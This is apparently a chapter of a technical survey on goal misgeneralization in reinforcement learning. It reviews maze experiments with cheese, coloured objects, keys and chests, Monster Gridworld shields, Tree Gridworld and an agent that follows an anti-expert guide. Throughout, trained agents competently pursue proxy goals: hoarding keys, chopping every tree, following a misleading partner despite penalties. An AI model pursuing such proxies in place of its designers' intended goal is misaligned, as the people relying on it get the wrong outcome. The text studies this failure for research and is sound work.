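In another experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese within a limited square around the usual corner in a share α of training levels, and exactly in the corner in the rest. The test still put it anywhere. Domain randomization did badly for every size of square. Langosco and colleagues had found steady improvement as their region grew, but they drew the cheese's position from that region in every training maze. The range of positions and the share of levels that use it both matter.

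Regret-based training helped in some of these cases. When the cheese lay outside the square, the network had to extrapolate, because the training distribution included no such positions and the edits could not move the cheese there. The second theorem does not cover these positions, so any success must have depended on how the network generalised from nearer ones.

### Checking that the mouse pursued the proxy

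A low return in the test could also mean that the mouse was unable to navigate the maze. To rule this out, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured two more scores. The first was the return in ordinary levels, which was high for every method and every α in both cheese tasks. The second was the proxy return in distinguishing levels, which was 1 if the mouse reached the corner or, in the other task, the dish. Training never used this second score.

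Proxy return was high where the return for the cheese was low, and it fell as the mice learned to reach the cheese. The gravity and mass experiments lacked this comparison.

The dish task gives cleaner evidence because collecting either the cheese or the dish ends the episode. When the two are apart, a mouse can collect one or neither, but not both. In the corner task, a mouse could visit the corner on its way to the cheese and score on both measures, so a high proxy return is informative mainly because the return for the cheese was low at the same time.

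Langosco and colleagues tested their own definition of goal misgeneralization on a similar problem. They used hand-written rules to generate paths through a 20-by-20 grid instead of training an agent. One set of paths took the shortest route to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, like the mouse going to the empty corner. Another set wandered at random unless it happened to meet a memorised route. They calculated a probability above 99.9% that the paths to the old position came from something pursuing a goal, compared with about 7% for the wandering paths. The definition therefore separates these two clear cases, though a trained agent's path may be less clear.

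*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a doctoral thesis (Marton, 2026), contains a less clear case. Marton trained a decision tree, a set of if-then tests that a person can read, as the agent's policy. The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal in the top right corner while avoiding lava, and neither the goal nor the lava moved during training. The trained tree contained roughly two rules: follow the wall, and don't step into lava. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck.

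Marton calls this goal misgeneralization, but by the definitions used here it looks more like a capability failure, because the agent did not competently reach the old corner or anything else. An agent trained with the goal in a fixed position can therefore learn a route that works only in the training layout, without learning to reach the goal or its usual place. The problem was visible in the tree before any test. After Marton retrained the agent with the goal and the lava in random positions, it solved the altered grids.

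### Creating levels that the generator never produces

When α is zero, neither replay nor the edits described so far can help, because every level has the cheese in its usual place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a version of level editing in which the last of the 12 changes moved the cheese to a random square. In the dish task, this change moved the cheese and the dish independently. The adversary could then turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, and the mice learned to pursue the cheese even at α = 0. This worked with both estimated and exactly calculated regret.

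They also tried a restricted version, in which the last edit put the cheese in a random place with probability α and otherwise returned it to the corner (or, in the other task, to the dish). This version did worse than the edits that didn't move the cheese. When the program edited one of the rare distinguishing levels, it usually turned the copy back into an ordinary level, so it could not build up a supply of distinguishing ones.

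Here α describes only the first source of levels, so success at α = 0 does not show that the original zero-shot problem is solved. By the end of training, the mouse had trained on many levels with the cheese away from its usual place, so the test no longer required extrapolation or a new combination.

The designers had to let edits move the cheese and give the correct reward wherever it ended up, but they did not have to know that the corner was a proxy. When no level that distinguishes the goal from the proxy is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert for help, which Trinh and colleagues tested in CoinRun.

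## Maze with coloured objects: a goal with two identifying features

In the mazes with cheese, the proxy was a separate place or object. Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which the two features, colour and shape, belonged to the same object. They rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each training maze. In the test mazes, they replaced this line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both placed at random, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape.

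The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. Given chance variation between mazes, the true rate could be between about 82% and 94%.

### An unfamiliar value on each object

Colour and shape are both unordered factors, and each had only one value in training. The yellow gem differs from the training target in shape, and the red line differs in colour. Both objects therefore involve extrapolation on an unordered factor. The test isn't a new combination, because that would require every value to have occurred in training, and the agent had never had a red target or a gem.

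Kirk and colleagues rank this as the hardest kind of shift, yet the agent usually still reached one of the objects. Getting through a maze depends mainly on the walls, which varied in the same way as before. The unfamiliar values mostly affected which object the agent headed for.

Interpolation between a gem and a line has no clear meaning, because no shape lies between them. Interpolation between colours can have a meaning, because a computer image stores each colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is (255, 255, 0) and pure red is (255, 0, 0), so an orange of (255, 128, 0) is about halfway between them. If an agent had trained on both yellow and red lines, an orange line would be interpolation in the green number. Here the agent trained only on yellow lines, so there was no range to interpolate within.

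### What the training reward left open

Every target in training was a yellow line. The designers might have wanted the agent to seek yellow objects, lines, only yellow lines, or anything that is either yellow or a line. These four goals have the same optimal policies in every training maze, so more training of the same kind could not distinguish between them.

They differ in the test. The table gives each object's reward under each goal, ignoring route length, and the regret of an agent that goes to the gem.

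| Intended goal | Reward for yellow gem | Reward for red line | Regret of choosing the gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow things | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lines | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only yellow lines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything yellow or line-shaped | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines rather than gems, and Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only under that condition. If only yellow lines count, no policy can get any reward in the test mazes, so every policy has zero regret.

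In CoinRun, the test levels still contained the coin, so the original reward function applied unchanged. In the coloured maze, someone has to decide how to extend the reward to objects that never appeared in training. The maze experiment is therefore better evidence of which feature the agent relied on than of a failure to learn the right goal.

### A test with only familiar colours and shapes

This would test new combinations only if training included red objects and gems. For example, each training maze could contain a yellow line, which earns a reward, and a red gem, which earns nothing, with the episode ending when the agent touches either. The test would again offer a yellow gem and a red line, so only the pairings of colour and shape would be new.

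A simpler design would hold out one pairing, the yellow gem, and show the agent everything else, including red lines. But the reward for red lines would settle much of the question during training. If red lines earn a reward, the goal cannot be "yellow things", and testing with a yellow gem only shows whether the agent also pursues yellow objects that aren't lines. If red lines earn nothing, the goal cannot be "lines", and the test shows whether the agent pursues anything yellow or only yellow lines.

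For either colour or shape alone to identify the goal throughout training, the designers have to hold out every pairing that is yellow or a line but not both. Four colours and four shapes make 16 pairings: the yellow line, nine that are neither yellow nor a line, and six that have exactly one of these features. Training can use the yellow line and the nine with neither feature, which together include every colour and every shape. The other six are for the test.

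The agent might also learn from the unrewarded objects to avoid red things or gems, in addition to seeking yellow things or lines. This would complicate the test, because each object in it would have one feature that attracts the agent and one that repels it.

### Three colour channels

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to find out why the original agent chose the gem. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a version reduced to 64 by 64, so each square in a maze of 25 by 25 squares is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, they found that the reduction completely erased the line about half of the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When the objects remained, they were only one to four coloured pixels.

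The original agent therefore often had no red line to choose, and when a line was visible, it had hardly any shape. For this reason, Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the preference for the gem relatively weak evidence.

They built a simpler version in which every maze is 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, the colours are pure and the shapes stay visible. Touching either object ends the episode. The first agent they trained to reach a yellow line again preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They then trained 100 agents the same way, changing only the random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes.

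To check that the agents could still navigate, the researchers measured episode length. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. In a maze with a yellow line and an invisible object, an agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. The researchers therefore treated choosing an object in 80% of episodes as a full preference for it.

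Most of the 100 agents navigated well and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it to the gem. With a blue line, some agents could no longer navigate properly. All three line colours were new to the agents, but blue was further from yellow in the network's input, which represents each colour as three numbers. Red and green each differ from yellow in one of these numbers, and blue differs in all three.

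Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the preferences to the colour channel (the layer of red, green or blue numbers) that an agent uses to find its target. The table shows what each channel contains when the background is black.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
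| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to prefer colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it sees a familiar line and an unfamiliar gem. If it goes to the line, it appears to prefer shape, although it has used the same rule both times. For an agent that relies on the red channel, the two results should be reversed. The yellow line looks the same in both channels during training, so the reward doesn't favour either channel.

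### How much the channels explain

The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were spread unevenly over the three colour channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why the red and green lines gave such different results. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more similar. Given a choice between a red and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

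If the channel determines the choice, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The two preferences were correlated across the 100 agents, but the first accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. The researchers suggest that it may have learned the shape and also come to favour green.

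Another 100 agents trained on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel shows the target. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization, because the agents had no choice of channel. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the agents went for each, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain. In their abstract they attribute the behaviour to the choice of channel, but in their conclusion they attribute only part of it to that choice, which fits the results better.

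### The same training with a different random seed

In these experiments the random seed determines the network's initial weights and the mazes the agent trains on, while the reward, the algorithm and the kind of maze stay the same. Two agents trained with different seeds can both learn to reach the yellow line reliably and still choose differently in the test. The range of 82% to 94% for the original result covers chance differences between mazes but gives little information about what another training run would produce. Langosco and colleagues reported consistent behaviour across several seeds, but several runs can easily miss a rare outcome.

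To look for rare outcomes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so the agents had more ways to detect the target. The researchers tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines that appeared in a single channel.

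If one training run in 512 produces a certain behaviour, a researcher who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, the researcher would need to train more than 1,500. In CoinRun, the agents from all ten seeds ran to the end of the level. With 95% confidence, this only shows that at most 26% of training runs would produce a different outcome (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26). Testing one agent in thousands of levels doesn't lower this bound, because the agent still comes from a single training run.

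### Larger objects and a preference for shape

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a later maze study, found the opposite preference. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape. Twelve of these agents each learned a different combination of three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Shape generally influenced the twelve agents' choices more than colour.

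Whether an agent favoured shape or colour also depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly attracted to diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature.

Brown and Young connect the preference for shape with earlier findings that convolutional networks tend to classify images by shape. This can't fully explain the reversal, because Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network. The size of the objects may matter more. Each square in Brown and Young's mazes covered 16 by 16 pixels, enough to show a cross or a ring clearly, while the original line and gem often covered only a few pixels or were invisible. The two studies also used different network designs and colours, so the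 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so the difference between the cross and the diamond could be partly due to chance.

These twelve agents also faced extrapolation, because each had trained with only one colour and one shape. Brown and Young trained other agents with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, and they tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. If the goal was a red cross and the other object a blue ring, a test with a red ring and a blue cross would use only familiar colours and shapes in new combinations, as in the design above. But their main comparison of colour and shape excludes the agents trained with a second object, so it does not show whether the preference for shape also holds for new combinations.

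## Keys and shields: useful means when quantities change

In the earlier experiments, the proxy was a place, a dish or a colour that happened to go with the target. A proxy can also be something the agent needs to reach its goal. A key is worth fetching while there is a locked chest for it to open, so an agent that picks up every key does well when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful.

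### Twice as many keys as chests

Following an idea from Matthew Barnett, Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist, another Procgen game, into a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it and opens a chest by touching it while carrying a key. Each chest opened uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

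In the test, the agent regularly made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that agents may learn this objective because they encounter keys more often than the reward.

The game displays the keys the agent already has in the top right corner of the screen, and sometimes the agent also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. Even an agent that wanted to own as many keys as possible would gain nothing from this, so in these episodes "go to anything that looks like a key" describes the behaviour better than "collect keys".

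The average return was much lower in the test than in training. That is weak evidence by itself, because the most chests an agent can open is the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller, and this maximum may have differed between training and test. The detours for useless keys are better evidence, because they show that the agent could still navigate but pursued the wrong objects.

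### The value of one more key

Suppose the agent holds k keys and u chests are still closed. With the keys in hand it can open min(k, u) chests, where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. One more key is therefore worth

min(k + 1, u) − min(k, u) chests,

which is 1 when k is less than u and 0 otherwise.

| Maze | Keys held | Chests still closed | Chests it can open now | With one more key | Value of that key |
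|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In a training maze with n keys and 2n chests, the value never reaches zero. An agent that has opened j chests holds at most n − j keys, while 2n − j chests are still closed, so closed chests always outnumber its keys by at least n. As in the example of the delivery robot whose basket held five parcels, there is a threshold below which "fetch every key" and "fetch the keys you need" lead to the same behavior.

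A key is useless if the episode will end before the agent can reach a chest, or if walls cut off all the chests. Training may therefore have included a few useless keys, but never because the agent already had enough.

A useless key also costs time. Take a discount factor of 0.999 and a limit of 128 steps per episode, and suppose the agent holds three keys and could open the last three chests after 10, 20 and 30 steps. Its return would be

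0.999^9 + 0.999^19 + 0.999^29 ≈ 2.94.

If the agent first makes a 20-step detour for a spare fourth key, it opens every chest 20 steps later and its return falls by only 2%, to about 2.89. But if it makes seven such detours to collect every spare key, it uses up 140 steps, and the episode ends before it opens any chest, so it gets no reward.

### New combination or extrapolation

Langosco and colleagues give the ratios of keys to chests but not the number of each, and whether the test is interpolation, extrapolation or a new combination depends on those numbers. If the context factor is the ratio itself, the test is extrapolation, because the ratio was always one half in training and is 2 in the test.

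If the factors are the two counts, suppose that the number of keys in training ranged from a to b, so that the number of chests ranged from 2a to 2b. A test maze with c chests has 2c keys. Both counts are familiar only if c is at least 2a and 2c is at most b, or

2a ≤ c ≤ b/2.

This can hold for some value of c only if b is at least four times a. If the training mazes have one to four keys, a test maze with four keys and two chests is a new combination, but one with six keys and three chests requires extrapolation in the number of keys. If the training mazes have three to six keys, every test maze requires extrapolation in the number of keys, the number of chests, or both.

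The proxy can mislead the agent in every category. Every test maze has more keys than chests, so some of its keys are worth nothing.

### Three keys and ten chests

In the later version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an ordinary training level always has 3 keys and 10 chests, and a test level always has 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse moves through the same kind of 13-by-13 maze as in the cheese tasks. The episode ends when the mouse has opened as many chests as the level allows, or after 128 steps. If the mouse can reach everything, that maximum is three in both kinds of level, so it cannot explain a difference in how many chests the mouse opens.

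When training contains only ordinary levels, the test is extrapolation in both the number of keys and the number of chests. If we count only the objects that the mouse can reach, the test is still always extrapolation on keys, but only sometimes on chests. Walls occasionally cut off most of the chests, so a few training levels may have had just three within reach, but none had more than three keys.

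The proxy rewards collecting keys as well as chests. It does not agree exactly with the intended goal even in ordinary levels, because it favours fetching keys earlier than is best. The intended goal can also justify fetching two keys in a row, if the second is close by and saves a longer walk later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore call the levels with few keys only approximately non-distinguishing. Even a level with ten keys may hardly distinguish the two goals if all the keys lie along the shortest route between the chests.

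With domain randomization, which samples levels from a fixed distribution, the mice pursued keys too eagerly when fewer than about 10% of the training levels had many keys and few chests. They trained for 400 million steps, twice as long as in the cheese tasks. At one new level per 128 steps, they trained on about 3.1 million levels, so 10% is more than 300,000 levels.

The threshold may be high because pursuing the proxy loses the mouse little reward. The mouse opens any chest it walks over while it has a key, so it will open some even when it is looking for more keys. If it still opens two of the three, it loses about a third of the reward in those levels. When those levels make up 1% of training, that is about 0.3% of the total reward. A mouse that goes to the dish when the cheese is elsewhere loses all the reward in that level, and a 1% share of such levels was enough.

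### How a poor estimate of regret favoured the wrong levels

Level editing with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization in this task. The estimate uses the mouse's best result in a level as the best possible result, so it works only if the mouse sometimes does well by luck. A mouse wandering with a key will soon bump into a chest if the maze has ten, but it is unlikely to open all the chests by chance if there are only three.

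Suppose the mouse has never opened more than one chest in a level with many keys, and now opens one on every attempt. Ignoring discounting, the estimated regret is 0, but the true regret is 2. In a level with many chests, the mouse once opened three and now averages two, so the estimated and true regret are both 1. A program that keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret will discard the first level, where the mouse could have learned something new.

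With estimated regret, the adversary therefore did not favour distinguishing levels as it had in the cheese tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the flexibility of level editing became a disadvantage, because the poor estimates harmed it even more than they harmed prioritised replay. This is probably because the program made edited copies of the levels it had wrongly kept, which filled its store with similar levels.

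Level editing worked much better when the program calculated the best possible return exactly. The calculation is harder than finding the shortest path to a piece of cheese, because the mouse has to choose which keys and chests to visit and in what order. In an ordinary level there are 6 orders for the three keys and 720 ordered choices of three chests out of ten. There are also 5 ways to interleave keys and chests so that the mouse always has a key when it needs one. That gives

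6 × 720 × 5 = 21,600 sequences.

The program uses the shortest paths to count the steps in each sequence, then picks the best sequence. A level with ten keys and three chests gives the same total. Few practical tasks would allow such a complete search.

### How to tell that an agent wants keys

In the cheese tasks, it was easy to check whether the mouse had reached the corner or the dish. For keys, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the average number of keys the mouse carried during the test. Since there were at most three chests to open, an average above three suggests that it was collecting too many. The average was high where the return was low, as expected if the mice were pursuing keys.

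A full inventory of keys is a weaker measure than a visit to the corner. The mouse picks up any key it touches and can spend at most three, so a mouse that had merely lost the ability to find chests would also end up with a full inventory. A stricter test would compare the mouse's route with those of two hand-written programs, one that collects keys and one that opens chests, each as fast as possible.

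An agent can also have a good reason to carry spare keys. If the mouse could see only the squares around it, it would not know how many chests lay ahead or how far away the next key was, so picking up a nearby spare would be sensible. In this experiment, the mouse receives the whole maze and its inventory as input, so it has the information it needs to stop at three.

Mice also had trouble with the reverse shift. Those that trained only on levels with ten keys and three chests did not get a high return in levels with three keys and ten chests. These results do not show whether the mice pursued a different goal or just lacked practice at searching for scarce keys.

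### Shields after the monsters have gone

In the keys task, the experimenters decided when keys would stop being useful, whereas in Monster Gridworld, a game by Shah and colleagues, the agent's own actions determine when shields stop being useful. The 14-by-14 grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. It can store up to ten shields. Monsters chase the agent and have a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent cannot simply outrun them.

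Shields never earn a reward and are useful only against monsters, so the best policy concentrates on shields while monsters are present and on apples once they have gone. As with the keys, another shield is worth nothing once the agent has enough for every remaining monster.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. They used ten random seeds for each length, dropped the best and the worst, and ran each of the remaining eight agents for 100 episodes. The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random, which suggests they did so only by accident.

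If episode length is the context factor, testing on 200-step episodes is extrapolation for agents trained on either 25-step or 100-step episodes, yet only the 25-step agents misgeneralised. This is because the 100-step agents had plenty of practice in a world without monsters. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, but after that the trained agents had often destroyed them all.

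Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trained agent destroys the last monster at step 40. It can then collect one apple every five steps, but if it keeps preferring shields, it collects none.

| Episode length | Steps without monsters | Share of the episode | Apples lost by always preferring shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 12 |
| 200 | 160 | 80% | 32 |

For an agent trained on 100-step episodes, the longer test only raises the share of time spent in a familiar situation from 60% to 80%, and training had already penalised the agent by 12 apples per episode for preferring shields. An agent trained on 25-step episodes spends most of the test in a situation it has hardly ever met, and training had barely penalised it for preferring shields.

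The real agents trained in 25-step episodes did not ignore apples completely. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that fit the short training episodes, from "prefer shields only while there are monsters" to "always prefer shields", and place these agents somewhere in the middle. The agents ate some apples in training and got points for them, but the short episodes gave them little reason to prefer apples.

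### A change that depends on the player

The definition of a context fits this game awkwardly. Episode length is a context factor because the experimenter fixes it in advance and it stays the same throughout. But the agent observes only the grid and its number of shields, so it cannot tell a 25-step episode from a 200-step one unless it counts steps in its memory. The first 25 steps of both look the same, and a longer episode matters only because it gives the agent time to reach new situations.

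The agent should change its behaviour according to the number of monsters, but that number is part of the ordinary state, like a robot's battery charge, and it depends on how well the agent plays. In the same 200-step episode, a skilful agent will spend most of its time without monsters, while a clumsy one never gets rid of them. The clumsy agent could have the same excessive preference for shields, but the test would not reveal it.

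Regret is more useful here than the categories. The return an agent loses in a 200-step episode by always preferring shields depends only on the rules of the game and the length of the episode. But, as with the battery charge, the settings alone do not determine whether a test is inside the range of an agent's experience.

An experimenter could make the number of monsters a proper context factor by starting some episodes with none. Agents would then practice without monsters even in 25-step episodes. If these agents behaved correctly in 200-step episodes, it would confirm that the lack of such practice caused the error, not the short episodes themselves.

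### Trees that grow back more slowly as the agent cuts them down

Tree Gridworld, also by Shah and colleagues, removes the experimenter's part in the shift altogether. The agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees and earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. There are no episodes and no resets, and the agent keeps learning as it acts. When there are fewer than ten trees, the chance that a new one appears in a given step is

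r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)),

where n is the number of trees still standing.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.8% | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 24.3% | 4.1 steps |
| 3 | 17.3% | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 8.7% | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |

A standing tree is therefore a means to future trees as well as a source of reward. Chopping the last one earns 1 point and practically ends the supply. If the agent spares it and chops only the new trees that appear beside it, it earns about 0.087 points per step indefinitely. Ignoring walking time, sparing the tree is better for any discount factor above about 0.92.

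The agent ran on 256 copies of the grid at once. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so most grids had ten trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose and the number of trees fell, until most grids had none left. The agent then got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last one to three trees alone, and the forests recovered. By the end it chopped freely only when there were at least seven trees, and the grids usually had between six and nine.

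To follow this change, Shah and colleagues measured the agent's affinity for trees, a score where 0 means moving at random and 1 means chopping as fast as possible. They calculated it for each number of trees from one to ten, in 200-step trials where every tree grew back immediately. Just before the collapse, the agent had a clear affinity for trees even when only one to three were left. The trials placed trees at random, but the last trees in a real grid tend to be far from the agent, so the scores are only a rough guide to its behavior in the real grid.

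Shah and colleagues interpret the collapse as goal misgeneralization. Until then, the agent had been so bad at chopping that every improvement earned more reward, so its experience fit both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". One could object that the agent had the right goal but did not yet know how trees grow back. By Shah and colleagues' definition, the collapse counts as goal misgeneralization only if a little tuning at that point would have made the agent chop sustainably. This is plausible for an agent that can already walk to a tree and chop it, but the affinity scores do not measure it.

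None of the categories of shift describes what happened. The grid size and the rule for new trees never changed, so there was only one context and no separate test. If we treat the number of trees as a factor anyway, it fell from about ten to none, beyond anything in the agent's early experience, because the agent had become competent.

Longer episodes helped in the monster game because the monsters returned in every new episode, so the agent could keep practising both situations. That remedy is not available here, because an agent in a grid without trees has nothing to practise on. If all 256 grids were bare, a new tree would appear somewhere only about once every 3,900 steps. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of a new tree to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and the forest never recovered.

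## A guide that is always right in training

Shah and colleagues tested what happens when an agent that learned by following a reliable guide meets an unreliable one. Most of the earlier experiments used agents built to show goal misgeneralization, but Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind built this one to learn from demonstrations. They described it in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) and in a journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023). "Cultural transmission" here means passing knowledge from one individual to another.

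### Spheres in a hidden order

The agent moves through a simulated landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. In each episode the spheres have a randomly chosen cyclic order, which the agent does not know. It gets 1 point for the first sphere it enters, then gains 1 point for each correct next sphere and loses 1 point for each wrong one. After a mistake, the scoring treats the current sphere as if it were the first. The agent can follow the cycle in either direction, so five spheres allow 12 cycles, and a random guess at the cycle has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

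In training, a scripted program called the expert bot moves through the same landscape and always visits the spheres in the correct order. The agent gets no reward for following the bot, but by doing so it avoids mistakes that would reduce its reward. The bot disappears and reappears at random during an episode, so the agent also has to remember the order. Its network has a memory for this purpose and takes the reward from the previous step as one of its inputs.

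During training, the network also had to predict the bot's position relative to the agent. Agents trained without this second task ignored the bot and scored nothing.

The trained agent copied the bot faithfully. In 1,000 trials run by Bhoopchand and colleagues, the bot demonstrated one of the two equally rewarding directions, and every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had seen.

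### Following the anti-expert

Shah and colleagues paired the trained agent with three kinds of partner: the expert, a bot that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The partner no longer disappeared during the episode. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, in worlds 32 metres square with obstacles and five spheres.

With the expert, the agent typically visited the spheres correctly on its first try. With the anti-expert, it followed just as capably, but collected repeated penalties and scored far below the 0 or 1 point that acting at random or doing nothing would usually earn. Both pairings used worlds of the same size, larger than any in the agent's training, so size cannot explain the difference.

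The same agent got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down. That capability failure hurt its score much less, because an agent that stays in one place loses hardly any points, while one that follows the anti-expert loses a point at nearly every sphere.

### A new partner or a new combination

Kirk and colleagues leave multi-agent games out of their survey, but note that one can model the other players as part of the environment's dynamics. The type of partner is then an unordered context factor, and the expert is its only value in training. By this description, the anti-expert is extrapolation on an unordered factor, which they rank as the hardest kind of shift.

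We could instead use two factors, the order that earns points and the order that the partner demonstrates. With five spheres, each order can be any of 12 cycles, which makes 144 pairings. Training includes only the 12 in which the two orders match. For any rewarded cycle, exactly one other cycle shares none of its neighbouring pairs, and the anti-expert traces that cycle as long as it never doubles back. In other episodes, an expert demonstrates the same path and is right, so only the pairing is new.

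The second description explains the result better, because Bhoopchand and colleagues had also tried other partners that were new to the agent.

| Partner | Type present in training? | Demonstrated order correct? | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert bot | yes | yes | followed it and remembered the order |
| Recording of a human player | no | yes | followed it and remembered the order, best in empty worlds with four spheres |
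| Expert bot with up to 30% noise in its movements | no | mostly | found the order and remembered it |
| Anti-expert | no | no | followed it to the wrong spheres |

A new type of partner did little harm as long as the demonstrated order was right. The second description also explains why the agent remained competent. Its inputs don't label the partner as an expert or an anti-expert, and until the first penalty it observes exactly what it would when following an expert in an episode where that order was correct. The first description fits the randomly moving bot better, because the bot's path resembles no demonstration from training.

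### Whether the agent could have done better

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the test. One could object that this agent was not, since it failed to find the order in an episode without any partner. Perhaps it followed the anti-expert because it had no other way to score.

Bhoopchand and colleagues plotted another episode that answers this objection. The bot demonstrated the correct order for the first 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. By then the agent had been visiting the spheres in the correct order for some time, but it followed the bot to the wrong spheres. In a similar episode the bot disappeared at the halfway point, and the agent carried on correctly. The agent could therefore remember a correct order and use it without help, but it followed the bot when the two conflicted. These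 are plots of single episodes, so they do not show how often this happens.

In another episode, the bot demonstrated a wrong order and then disappeared. The agent repeated the wrong path alone. Its proxy goal was therefore closer to "do what the partner demonstrated" than to "stay near the partner".

### Penalties as a warning

In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin gets zero reward, as it does at every other step before the end of a level, so the reward doesn't indicate the mistake. Here the agent loses a point for every wrong sphere and receives that information at the next step. The agent could use it without breaking the zero-shot rule, which allows a policy to adapt within an episode.

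The penalties contain enough information to solve the task. Suppose the correct cycle is A, B, C, D, E, and the anti-expert leads the agent from A to C, then to E, then to B. The agent gets 1 point followed by three penalties, which rule out the neighbouring pairs A–C, C–E and E–B. Of the 12 possible cycles, only the correct one contains none of these pairs. An agent that drew this conclusion would make no more mistakes.

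The next table applies the scoring rules to 20 sphere visits.

| Behaviour | Score after 20 visits |
|---|---|
| Follow the expert | 20 |
| Follow the anti-expert for four visits, then use the correct cycle | 14 |
| Choose each next sphere at random | about −2.6 on average |
| Follow the anti-expert throughout | −18 |

Shah and colleagues had a less demanding ideal, in which the agent stops following the anti-expert after the first penalty and explores. That would also have brought reward quickly, because after one penalty each of the three unvisited spheres is correct with probability 2/3.

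The network did sometimes register penalties. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a unit in its memory that became active whenever the agent entered a sphere. A penalty weakened this response when the agent was alone, but not when the expert was present. This evidence comes from one unit in a few plotted episodes, but it fits the behaviour of an agent that disregards penalties while it has a guide.

### Why training favoured trust

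One policy always copies the guide, and another copies it until the penalties accumulate. When the guide is an expert that is always right, the penalties never accumulate, so both policies earn the same reward and training cannot favour the second.

Training may even have taught the agent to ignore penalties. An agent following an expert might sometimes touch a wrong sphere by accident and be penalized. The expert was still right, so the best response was to keep following it.

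A short calculation shows how much depends on the mix of guides. Let u be the share of episodes with an anti-expert, and let e be the probability that a visit behind a reliable guide ends in an accidental penalty. If accidents are independent, then after k penalties in a row the probability that the guide is an anti-expert is

u / (u + (1 − u)e^k).

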